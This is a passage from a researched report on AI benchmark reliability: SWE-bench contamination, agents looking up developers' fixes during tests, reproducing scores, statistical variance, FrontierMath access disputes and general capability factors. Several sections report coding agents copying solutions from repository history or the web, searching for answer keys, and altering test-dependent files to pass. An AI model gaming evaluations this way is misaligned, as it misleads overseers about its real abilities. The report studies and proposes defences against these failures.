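- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and several lines of code from Astropy, an astronomy library. The developer's fix deleted those lines, so they were already in the public code before the fix. An agent working on the task would see them in the repository anyway.

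The probe shows that SWE-bench tasks or their solutions were in the training data of all three models. It doesn't measure how many points this added to their scores. A model may recall a fix only after persistent questioning, or may be able to repair the bug without remembering the fix. OpenAI also did not report the share of tasks for which it found strong evidence of contamination.

The 31 almost impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved give a rough estimate of how much memory raised its score. If it solved all of them from memory, they added 6.2 points. The true effect could be smaller, because some solutions may have been good guesses, or larger, because memory may also have helped with fair tasks not counted here.

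OpenAI found fewer and milder cases when it ran the same probe on SWE-Bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete fix. This was one reason OpenAI recommended that benchmark at the time.

### Looking up the fix during the test

On SWE-Bench Pro, an agent could often find the developer's fix in the repository's history or on the web and copy it. VentureBeat reported in May 2026 that an audit by Datacurve, the maker of DeepSWE, had found copied answers in more than 12% of the runs it reviewed for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7.

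Artificial Analysis removed SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index the following month because of such copying. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 had scored 31 points on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on the index's other tests. The *Coding Agent Index Methodology* lists three other benchmarks for the current version.

Cursor, a company that sells coding agents, measured how much the copying affected scores. It ran agents with the usual access, then ran them again with the history hidden and the internet restricted (Jain, *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*).

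| Model | SWE-Bench Pro, usual access → restricted | SWE-bench Multilingual, usual access → restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Composer 2.5 | 74.7% → 54.0% | 79.2% → 71.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 87.1% → 73.0% | 91.2% → 82.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | change of less than 1 point | 76.3% → 76.1% |

GPT models generally lost less. For example, GPT-5.5 at its highest setting fell from 77.8% to 74.4% on SWE-bench Multilingual. Cursor has a commercial interest in these comparisons and promotes its private benchmark, but its own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest loss on SWE-Bench Pro.

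An agent that copied a fix may still have been able to write one. Cursor also had a model read the records of all 731 SWE-Bench Pro runs by Opus 4.8, without telling it which had passed. The model classified 63% of the successful runs, about 400, as having retrieved the fix. When Cursor restricted access, the number of successes fell by only about 100. If those losses were all on tasks where the agent had copied the fix, it could solve about three quarters of the copied tasks without it.

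*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a more direct test. A leading model had copied solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it passed. With GitHub blocked, it still passed 237 of them. The other 114 are 15.6% of the benchmark's 731 tasks, close to the 14.1 points that Opus 4.8 lost in Cursor's experiment.

Dan and colleagues also cite a separate repair of the benchmark, *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, in which blocking leaks had a larger effect. One model failed 186 tasks it had previously passed and passed 15 it had previously failed. The 15 new passes show that results vary between runs even without copying, so the net loss of 171 tasks is a better estimate of the effect of blocking leaks than 186.

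The share of runs with copying can therefore be a poor guide to how much copying affects a score. Datacurve found copying in more than 12% of the Opus 4.6 runs it reviewed, but restricting access changed that model's score by less than a point in Cursor's tests. The two companies may have used different prompts and settings, which matter a great deal. Jain notes that agents tried to find the fix more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping.

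Other benchmarks have the same weakness as SWE-Bench Pro. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on two Poolside models, found that all four of the agent benchmarks it used were open to shortcuts of this kind. *Maco-RL* (2026) found copying in training runs as well as in tests on SWE-bench Verified. In RLVR, a verifier that accepts copied fixes rewards the agent for copying, so training may make the agent copy more often.

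### Passing the tests without doing the task

An agent can sometimes pass by changing the conditions of the test. In a few of Dan and colleagues' runs, agents altered files that the tests relied on but that were not part of the submitted patch. The tests passed in the agent's container but failed when the evaluators reran them on a fresh copy of the repository with the patch applied. The original passes therefore depended on something outside the patch, although this doesn't show whether the agents intended to cheat.

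Another shortcut is to write a program that produces the expected outputs of known tests but doesn't work for other inputs. *Multi-step SWE* guards against this by altering some public tests so that the right outputs change. A program that only stores the public answers will fail the altered tests. The benchmark's designers also attacked their own verifiers during development to find exploitable weaknesses.

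### What the defences can and cannot prevent

**Private test sets** are the most direct protection against recall and lookup, but they are hard to keep secret. To test commercial models on GSM1k, Zhang and colleagues had to send the problems to the companies that run those models. The researchers held back extra problems in case the others leaked, and promised to publish the set by June 2025.

A lower score on a private set doesn't prove that the public one is contaminated. When Deng and colleagues introduced SWE-Bench Pro, the best models solved fewer than 45% of its public tasks and fewer than 20% of those from companies' private code. Contamination could explain part of that difference, but the private tasks may also be harder. GSM1k gives better evidence of contamination because Zhang and colleagues matched its difficulty to that of the public set, GSM8K.

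**Fresh problems**, such as those in LiveCodeBench and MathArena, protect against recall without having to stay secret. But replacing the problems regularly makes it harder to compare scores from different years. An agent with web access may also find answers posted soon after a problem appears.

**Canary strings** are unusual sequences of characters that benchmark authors put in their files so that developers can find and remove those files from training data. They work only if developers search for them and copies of the benchmark still contain them. OpenAI recommends strict filtering and password protection for published test files. Neither would have kept Django's fixes out of the training data, because those fixes are also in Django's public code and release notes.

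**Restricted internet access** can stop agents from looking up answers. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), describes hiding the repositories' history and blocking a list of GitHub addresses. CAIS warns that more capable models may find other routes to the answers. Dan and colleagues instead block everything except the connection to the model, which closes more routes but also removes tools that programmers normally use. Jain argues that a test of ordinary software work may need to allow those tools, as long as they don't give the agent the answer.

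**Transcript review** can reveal copying that an evaluator did not expect. After removing the fixes from the repositories' history, Poolside used a grading model and human reviewers to check all of its models' runs and found no significant cheating. Review works best when the agent has to run a command to get the answer, because a model that remembers a fix can write it down without any sign of where it came from.

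SWE-Bench Pro V2 combines several of these defences. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed faulty tasks, and Claude Opus 5 then passed 99.4% of the remaining 642 tasks with web access blocked and the fixes removed from the repository history. Web lookup therefore can't be the main explanation for the score, but the model may have remembered the fixes, which were public before its release.

### Success on problems that models have not seen

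Memorisation does not seem to explain most benchmark gains, though critics sometimes conclude from such findings that it does. The leading models of 2024 did about as well on GSM1k as on GSM8K, and the leading models of 2026 lose little when evaluators alter AIME problems. Memorisation cannot explain the solutions to FrontierMath Erdős, because those problems were unsolved when Epoch AI chose them.

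Models can solve new problems, but some gains on old benchmarks may not be real. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 14.8 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Multilingual when both had the usual access to the internet and the repositories' history. Its lead was 6.0 points when that access was restricted.

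## How do outsiders reproduce a reported score, and how much of a gain survives?

Hiding published fixes from a coding agent can lower its SWE-Bench Pro score by 14 points or more. Less obvious choices, such as the agent harness or the company whose servers run the model, can change the score just as much. If an outsider gets a lower score than the developer, the developer may have exaggerated, or the two may have run different tests under the same name.

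### What an evaluator has to match

To repeat a score, an evaluator needs the same model version, prompt, harness, tools, reasoning effort (how much the model reasons before it answers), token limit, number of attempts, answer extraction and grader.

Even simple benchmarks have no agreed settings. GPQA Diamond has 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares four software packages that run it and finds four different prompts and three default temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. When Epoch AI varied both settings for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%. However, repeated runs with identical settings varied by about as much, so the prompt may have had no effect.

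Small contests and agent benchmarks are more sensitive. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) measured how technical settings affect small open models. It found differences even between runs with the same settings but different random seeds, the numbers that determine a run's random choices.

| What changed | Benchmark and model | Effect on the score | Reported by |
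|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | AIME 2024, nine small models | up to 15 points | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
| Temperature | three mathematics benchmarks, nine small models | up to 15 points | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
| Hardware | AIME 2024, OpenRS-1.5B | up to 8 points | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
| Evaluation software | AIME 2024, S1.1-7B | 22.2% or 17.7% | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
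| Agent harness | SWE-bench Verified, Kimi K2 Thinking | up to 15 points | Epoch AI |
| Agent harness | SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5 | 25 points | CAIS |
| Programming interface | tau-bench (customer service), a MiniMax model | 23 points | MiniMax, cited by Epoch AI |

Two evaluators may also use different models without knowing it. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found that some providers replaced a model's weights without notice. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to other providers, could also send requests for the same model to versions compressed to different degrees. Epoch AI found a provider on which gpt-oss performed the same at low, medium and high reasoning effort, because the setting never reached the model. Other providers cut replies short or returned empty ones.

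An evaluator also has to decide how to score failed requests. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* explains that Epoch AI retried failed requests to Google's Gemini 3 Pro at least ten times before marking the problems wrong. This happened with 3 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems. The model scored 19%, but would have scored 25% if it had solved all three.

Token limits that once seemed generous can become too low for newer models. In November 2025, Epoch AI increased its token budget for FrontierMath tenfold because models were increasingly running out, then reran several of the best recent ones. However, higher reasoning effort lowered an agent's accuracy in most of the comparisons by Kapoor and colleagues.

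### How much a score varies by chance

The standard error from the first section, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), is large for small benchmarks. At a score of 80%, it is about 7.3 points for a contest with 30 problems and 1.8 points for a benchmark with 500, so the 95% intervals are roughly ±14 and ±3.5 points.

These intervals are that wide because they allow for testing on other problems of the same kind. A second run on the same 500 problems should match more closely. Suppose a model always solves 350 of them, never solves 50, and solves each of the other 100 half the time. Its average score is 80%, and only those 100 problems make the score vary between runs. The standard deviation of a single run is √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5)/500, or 1 percentage point. NIST likewise finds that the simple formula gives much wider intervals than necessary for measuring how well a model does on a fixed set of problems.

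Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs for a contest as small as AIME, to reduce the effect of variation between runs. Even runs with the same total can differ in which problems the model solves. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 Tier 4 problems in each of two runs, one in the ChatGPT web app and one in Epoch AI's harness, but that it solved only four problems in both.

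To compare two models on the same problems, an evaluator should look at the problems on which they differ. Suppose that, out of 500 problems, model A alone solves 36 and model B alone solves 24. The two models have the same result on the other 440, so those problems don't affect the difference. A's lead is 12 problems, or 2.4 points, and its standard error is

√(36 + 24 − 12²/500) / 500 ≈ 0.0155,

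or about 1.5 points. The 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 5.4 points, so B could still be the better model on problems of this kind. Treating the two scores as unrelated would be less precise. If both were near 80%, the standard error of the lead would be about 2.5 points.

The paired calculation requires each model's result on every problem, so an evaluator who has only the two totals cannot do it. This is one reason for developers to publish per-problem results along with the overall percentage.

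### Training gains that disappeared

Hochlehnert and colleagues checked claims by several research groups that new reinforcement learning methods had improved small open models, including DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They reran the original and retrained models with the same evaluation software, ten times on each AIME contest. The table gives the average scores before and after the training.

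| Trained model | Original model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 28.7% → 28.9% | 22.3% → 21.3% |
| FastCuRL | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 28.7% → 36.3% | 22.3% → 27.0% |
| DeepScaleR | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 28.7% → 37.0% | 22.3% → 30.3% |
| Oat-Zero | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.7% → 28.0% | 8.7% → 8.8% |
| LIMR | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.7% → 30.7% | 8.7% → 7.8% |

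The Open-RS developers reported gains of 10 to 15 points on AIME and two other benchmarks, but none of the gains was statistically significant in the reruns. DeepScaleR still gained about 8 points on each AIME contest and less on other benchmarks.

Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret the smaller gains on AIME 2025 as a sign that the other methods had overfitted to older problems. This evidence is weak for FastCuRL, which gained 7.6 points on AIME 2024 and 4.7 on AIME 2025. Those gains differ by only about one standard error, even counting only variation between runs. The pattern is much clearer for Oat-Zero and LIMR, which gained 7 to 10 points on AIME 2024 and essentially nothing on AIME 2025. Both started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which could complete some of the 2024 problems word for word but none of the 2025 ones. AIME 2025 was also harder, which may have left these small models less able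 to show an improvement.

Other methods did better in the same reruns. OpenThinker-7B, trained on worked solutions from a stronger model, scored about 18 points higher than its original model on AIME 2024 and 19 points higher on AIME 2025. The failures therefore concern particular training methods and hasty measurements, and don't show that gains on mathematics benchmarks usually vanish.

### Who runs the tests again

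Several organisations regularly rerun benchmarks on commercial models. They include the nonprofits Epoch AI and CAIS, the companies Artificial Analysis and Vals AI, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, an agency of the US Department of Commerce. Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* reports results in areas such as finance, software and cybersecurity. Researchers at ETH Zurich and INSAIT, an institute at Sofia University, run MathArena (Balunovic et al.), and a Princeton-led team runs the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL).

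| Evaluator | What others can inspect | Funding and possible conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | full records of runs on public benchmarks, but only sample problems from FrontierMath | OpenAI funded FrontierMath, and xAI paid for an evaluation of Grok 4 |
| Artificial Analysis | prompts and marking rules, but five of the nine tests in its general index are private | a company that built some of the tests in its own index |
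| Vals AI | scores and running costs, but some test sets are private | a company; four search firms are partners on the index that compares search tools |
| MathArena | evaluation code and published contest problems | an academic project |
| CAIS | settings and a repaired copy of SWE-Bench Pro | a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI |
| HAL | records of all agent runs | an academic project; some team members also built benchmarks that it uses |
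| CAISI | settings and scores, but some benchmarks are private | a US government body that compares Chinese models with American ones |

Most of these groups use the same paid services as ordinary customers, so they depend on the provider to supply the right model. Early access, which Epoch AI had for GPT-5.4, can help an evaluator publish sooner, but the developer can refuse it. Evaluators can more easily control how open-weight models are run. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud hardware it chose, with the settings that DeepSeek recommends.

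Reproducing scores can also be expensive. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 to run 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks. Their harness spread the attempts over hundreds of virtual machines, which cut the running time from weeks to hours. Before that, only two of the nine benchmarks had results for four or more of these models tested with the same agent harness.

When a developer pays for an evaluation, that is a reason for caution but doesn't prove that the result is biased. In the evaluation that xAI paid for, Grok 4 scored just 2% on FrontierMath Tier 4, though network errors on eight of the 48 problems may have lowered that score. Epoch AI says it signed no confidentiality agreement and publishes all results.

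*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, posted online, proposes reducing this dependence by giving each evaluator several funders, none of them essential, and keeping AI companies off its board. It also proposes that outside evaluators produce every benchmark score in a model release. Developers currently choose most of the settings used to produce those scores.

### Developers' scores and outside scores

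Some outside scores have closely matched the developer's, and some have been higher. The table also includes a much larger difference, which TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* reported in April 2025 for OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath.

| Model and benchmark | Developer's score | Outside score | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, GPQA Diamond | 85.7% | 84.5% | Epoch AI |
| Grok 4, GPQA Diamond | 87.5% | 87.0% | Epoch AI |
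| Claude Opus 4.5, SWE-Bench Pro | 51.6% | 51.4% | CAIS |
| Claude Opus 4.6, SWE-Bench Pro | 53.4% | 56.7% | CAIS |
| GPT-5.4, SWE-Bench Pro | 57.7% | 50.5% or 54.7% | CAIS |
| o3, FrontierMath | over 25% | about 10% | Epoch AI, according to TechRepublic |

The GPQA figures come from a comparison of one leading model from each of eight developers. None of the reported scores differed significantly from Epoch AI's. Six of the eight were higher, and across all eight models the reported scores averaged 0.7 points higher. This is good evidence against large exaggerations on GPQA Diamond. The comparison could easily miss small ones, because Epoch AI's standard errors were 2 to 3 points and a discrepancy had to be about twice that size to count as significant.

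CAIS ran every model on SWE-Bench Pro in the same agent harness, Terminus-2, which has a command line and no special tools. GPT-5.4 scored 7.2 points below OpenAI's reported figure. When CAIS reran it in OpenAI's own harness, Codex, the gap shrank to 3.0 points, so the harness accounted for more than half of the original gap. Some of the remaining gap may be due to chance, since each score has a standard error of about 1.8 points, or to CAIS's restrictions on looking up fixes.

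The choice of harness can also change how models rank. With Terminus-2, GPT-5.4 mini scored 38.3% and the smaller GPT-5.4 nano 37.4%, but with Codex, nano scored higher, at 52.1% to mini's 50.7%. A common harness allows models to be compared under equal conditions, but its scores can understate the performance a customer would get from a developer's own product.

A developer's scores can all be accurate and still overstate how well its model compares with others. In its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI first reproduced the developer's GPQA Diamond result to rule out errors in its own set-up. The model scored 90%, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91%. But on PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another language, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and Opus scored 60%. DeepSeek's model performed about as well as two-month-old American models on the benchmarks in DeepSeek's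 report, but on CAISI's wider set its performance was close to that of GPT-5, which was eight months old.

CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it did not select them because DeepSeek did badly on them. But CAISI is part of the US government, so it has an interest in the comparison, and outsiders cannot check PortBench. CAISI found a similar discrepancy for GLM-5.2, another Chinese model. GLM-5.2's developer placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI measured it significantly below Opus 4.6 on a private software benchmark.

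### Who could see the FrontierMath problems?

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about a quarter of FrontierMath's unpublished problems. During the dispute that followed, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of it.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems. Epoch AI may test any model on them and publish the result, but needs written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else. It also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement, and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying, and Epoch AI acknowledged that it should have told them more.

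In a reply to the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the FrontierMath material. Outsiders cannot easily verify such a promise, and it does not rule out other uses of the problems, such as choosing between versions of a model. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI's result was accurate but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it before testing the model on held-out problems.

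When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI measured a score of about 10%, which was 15 points below the score OpenAI had reported. Chance cannot explain a gap of about four standard errors, but the two tests differed in several ways. OpenAI's test used an earlier set of 180 problems, and Epoch AI's used 290. OpenAI may also have used a stronger harness or let the model compute for longer. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* points out that OpenAI's December results also included a lower score, which matched Epoch AI's. The models also differed. According to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised*, OpenAI's Wenda Zhou said the company had optimised the released version for speed and cost.

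The drop therefore shows that the model customers could buy didn't match the advertised performance, at least under Epoch AI's conditions, but it doesn't show that OpenAI had trained on the problems.

The held-out problems allow a more direct check of whether access helped OpenAI's models. If it did, the models should do better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has than on the held-out ones. The results below come from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and its later report on GPT-5.4.

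| Model | Problems | Solved, solutions available to OpenAI | Solved, solutions held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

On Tier 4, both models did better on the problems that OpenAI could not see, the opposite of what a leak would produce. On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro did worse on the held-out problems, but the 10-point difference has a standard error of about 7.5 points. Epoch AI found neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences statistically significant.

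These results make a large advantage from access unlikely, but they don't rule out a smaller one. The held-out Tier 4 problems may be easier. For Tiers 1–3, OpenAI has the text of every held-out problem and lacks only Epoch AI's solutions, so it could in principle have solved the problems itself. A better test would compare scores on the same two groups of problems for models from developers with no access. If those models had a similar advantage on the held-out problems, the difference would come from difficulty. If their advantage were much larger, access might have been helping OpenAI's models.

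### Choosing which scores to publish

Suppose a developer has ten equally good versions of a model, and chance makes their measured scores vary with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest of the ten scores will be about 7.7 points above the true average. If the developer publishes only that score, even if they report it accurately, an outsider who retests the same version should expect most of those 7.7 points to disappear.

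*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documented that Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where users vote for the better of two anonymous replies, let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4. The Arena is not an automatically verifiable benchmark, because votes express preferences, but selecting the best result inflates any noisy score. The version on the public leaderboard was also not necessarily the one customers could use.

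Repeated entries also gave the company more users' prompts and votes. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. When they increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test that resembles the Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Because the test prompts were similar to the training data, the gain may be weak evidence of improvement on other work.

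Many of the researchers work for Cohere, which develops models and competes on the Arena. They disclose this, and say they began the study after noticing that users saw one of their models less often than its rivals. They accept that private testing has legitimate uses, but want the Arena to publish every version's score and limit how many a company can test at once. They suggest a maximum of three.

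A leaderboard for a fixed benchmark can apply the same rule only to tests it runs itself. If a developer downloads the problems and tests 27 versions in private, outsiders see only the scores the developer announces. They can still rerun the released model, and most of the points gained by picking the best score should then disappear.

### When a score is repeatable but wrong

Reproducing a score shows that a procedure gives consistent results, not that it measures the intended ability. Until June 2026, anyone who reran FrontierMath used problem statements and an answer key with errors affecting 42% of the problems. Independent evaluators could agree closely while all marking the same correct answers wrong. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the corrections raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly similar. The old scores were therefore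 more useful for comparing models than for judging how much mathematics a model could do.

The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* cites a review of 445 benchmark papers that found weaknesses in the definitions, choice of tasks or statistics of nearly all of them. Running the benchmarks more times would make many of the scores more precise but wouldn't correct these weaknesses.

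Reading the records of individual runs can reveal faults even when the total scores match. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search their agents' records and found that some agents had looked for the benchmark's answers on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, instead of doing the task. One agent for TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark, had received leaked test data, so the team discarded its results. The team also found that an instruction not to guess was unhelpful in AssistantBench, which tests web research, because Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes withheld a correct answer it had already found.

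Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that no leaderboard should appear without an audit trail. For a coding benchmark, this would include:

- how people reviewed the tasks, and which ones they removed
- any details that the tests require but the task descriptions omit
- what the evaluators did to prevent or detect leaked solutions
- the remaining uncertainty in the score
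- a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark, if there is one.

The last item would show directly how much of a model's lead depends on doubtful tasks. Outsiders cannot calculate this for SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro from OpenAI's audits, because OpenAI published its overall findings without a label for each task.

Ganhotra wants the same standard for developers' internal benchmarks. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on its internal Expert-SWE test, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. It gave no results for other companies' models and did not explain how it had built or checked the test. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the 4.6-point gain comes from better programming, a change of harness or a few faulty tasks.

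Publishing the full records of an evaluation reveals its problems. HAL can publish all its records, 2.5 billion tokens of model calls, because it mostly uses public benchmarks. Doing the same for FrontierMath would reveal problems meant to stay secret, so Epoch AI publishes records only for the sample questions. As a compromise, *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* suggests that companies give their internal tests to an outside evaluator, who would keep the questions private, run them on several companies' models and publish the results.

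## Do scores on different benchmarks rise together?

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, even when the subjects have little in common. A single number for each model, called the general factor, can therefore summarise much of the difference between models' scores and help evaluators predict scores that nobody has measured. The pattern may arise because one broad ability affects all the scores, or because developers have been improving many separate abilities at the same time.

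### How to extract a general factor

The calculation starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Researchers usually standardise each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that every benchmark has a variance of 1. They then calculate the correlation between each pair of columns.

Suppose that benchmarks in mathematics, coding and law all correlate with one another at 0.8. Their total variance is 3. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most between models, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. Here the three benchmarks are interchangeable, so each gets a weight of 1/√3, and the variance of the sum is

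(3 + 6 × 0.8) / 3 = 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.6.

This first component holds 2.6/3, or 87%, of the variance. The remaining 13% describes contrasts, such as being better at mathematics than at law.

PCA always produces a largest component, even from unrelated benchmarks. If the three correlations were zero, one component would still account for a third of the variance. Researchers therefore often run a parallel analysis, which repeats the calculation on random data and keeps only the real components that are larger than the random ones.

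Factor analysis instead splits each score into a part shared across benchmarks and a part specific to one, such as the effect of an unusual answer format. In the example, a single factor explains all three correlations if each benchmark's correlation with it, called its loading, is √0.8, or about 0.89, since 0.89 × 0.89 is about 0.8. The factor accounts for 80% of the variance, less than the 87% from PCA, because a principal component also includes some of the variance specific to each benchmark.

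Item response models come from educational testing. They estimate an ability for each test taker and a difficulty for each question, and link the two with an S-shaped curve. The curve accounts for how little room an AI model scoring 98% has to improve, whereas PCA and ordinary factor analysis assume straight-line relationships. Item response models can also compare students who sat different exams, which is useful because few AI models have been tested on every benchmark.

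### One large dimension and a smaller one

Earlier studies found general factors in the scores of models that are now obsolete. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) reviews two of these studies. Burnell and colleagues (2023) found an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks across 29 models. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found a factor that explained 66% of the variance across 591 models.

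*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026), a newer analysis, reports a similar result for 156 models' scores on ten widely used benchmarks from Artificial Analysis. Parallel analysis supported only one factor, which explained 75% of the variance. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on this factor, so it accounts for at least 58% (0.76²) of the variance in each one. Haznitrama and colleagues see this partly as a weakness of the benchmarks, many of which measure much the same thing.

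Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) used a more varied set of benchmarks, including video questions, games and computer use. The largest component explained about half the variance, and its weights on the benchmarks were all positive and fairly similar. But some scores were missing, and Epoch AI estimated them from the five most similar models, which may have made the scores look more uniform than they were.

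A smaller component was borderline statistically significant. It gave positive weights to benchmarks of agents doing office work, operating a computer or playing the factory game Factorio, and negative weights to two visual benchmarks and FrontierMath Tier 4. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so the article calls it "Claudiness". A model that scores high on this component is better at agentic tasks, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics, than its overall level would suggest.

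### Is the general factor just model size?

Larger models tend to score higher on almost every benchmark, so a general factor could mostly reflect model size. This matters for construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Two mathematics benchmarks should correlate more strongly with each other than either does with a history quiz. If all three correlate equally, the scores give no evidence of a mathematical ability distinct from general performance.

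Ruan and colleagues relied on the link between size and scores when they introduced observational scaling laws in 2024. Ordinary scaling laws predict a model's performance from its size or the computing power used to train it. Ruan and colleagues instead summarised 77 models' scores on seven benchmarks with three principal components, the largest of which held about 80% of the variance. They then predicted a model's score on another task as

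score ≈ σ(*β* · *s* + *α*),

where *s* is the list of the model's component values, *β* and *α* are numbers fitted to that task, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function. The researchers fitted the formula to weaker models and used it to predict the scores of stronger ones. According to Kearns, its predictions were more accurate than those based on size or computing power alone.

Kearns compared this method with factor analysis, using 4,395 open models and 19 groups of puzzles from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. The average rank correlation between groups was 0.64. Correlations for individual pairs ranged from 0.93, for two groups that both involve looking up details in a list, to 0.11, for a less similar pair. After Kearns removed the part of each score that the number of parameters could predict, the average fell to 0.48, so model size explains some of the correlation, but much of it remains.

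An ordinary factor model produced one dominant factor with 72% of the variance that the groups share. Kearns also built a model that includes size and uses an S-shaped curve, which gave two large factors with 41% and 36% and a third with 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was a stand-in for size, but a version with the curve and without size gave almost the same three shares. The curve, rather than the inclusion of size, seems to have split the factor, so the number of "abilities" found in a table of scores depends partly on the statistical model.

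Kearns then tested the methods on unseen tasks by leaving out one group of puzzles at a time and estimating the models' abilities from the other 18. Kearns fitted the prediction to the lowest 80% of scores on the omitted group and tested it on the top 20%.

| Basis of the prediction | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters only | 3.56 |
| Principal components, as in observational scaling laws | 1.47 |
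| Kearns's factors, with size included | 1.16 |

The factors did better than the principal components on 12 of the 19 groups, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of the gap in the averages comes from a single group. Both methods were more accurate than size alone on all 19, so a model's other scores contain useful information that its size does not. The comparison used multiple-choice puzzles and open models from early 2025 or before, so the error figures may not apply to current models.

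### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins different benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a form of item response model that treats whole benchmarks as the questions. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method with funding from Google DeepMind. They had 179 models and 38 benchmarks but only 1,324 scores, so more than 80% of the table was empty. The index models the expected score as

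score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI a slope of 0.21. Suppose model A has run only WeirdML and scored 59%, while model B has run only ARC-AGI and scored 72%. For A, the formula gives

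*C* = 145.4 + ln(0.59/0.41) / 0.08 ≈ 150.

The same calculation for B also gives about 150. The two models are equally capable on this scale, although B's percentage is higher and they have no benchmark in common.

The comparison works only because other models have been tested on both benchmarks. If the same models tend to score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI, those two scores probably represent the same level of capability. A chain of such overlaps can connect an old benchmark to a new one even if no model has been tested on both. One score is too little to place a model, so Epoch AI requires at least four between 10% and 90%. Its software estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope together. It then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so the numbers are meaningful only relative to one another.

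### What the index shows for 2026

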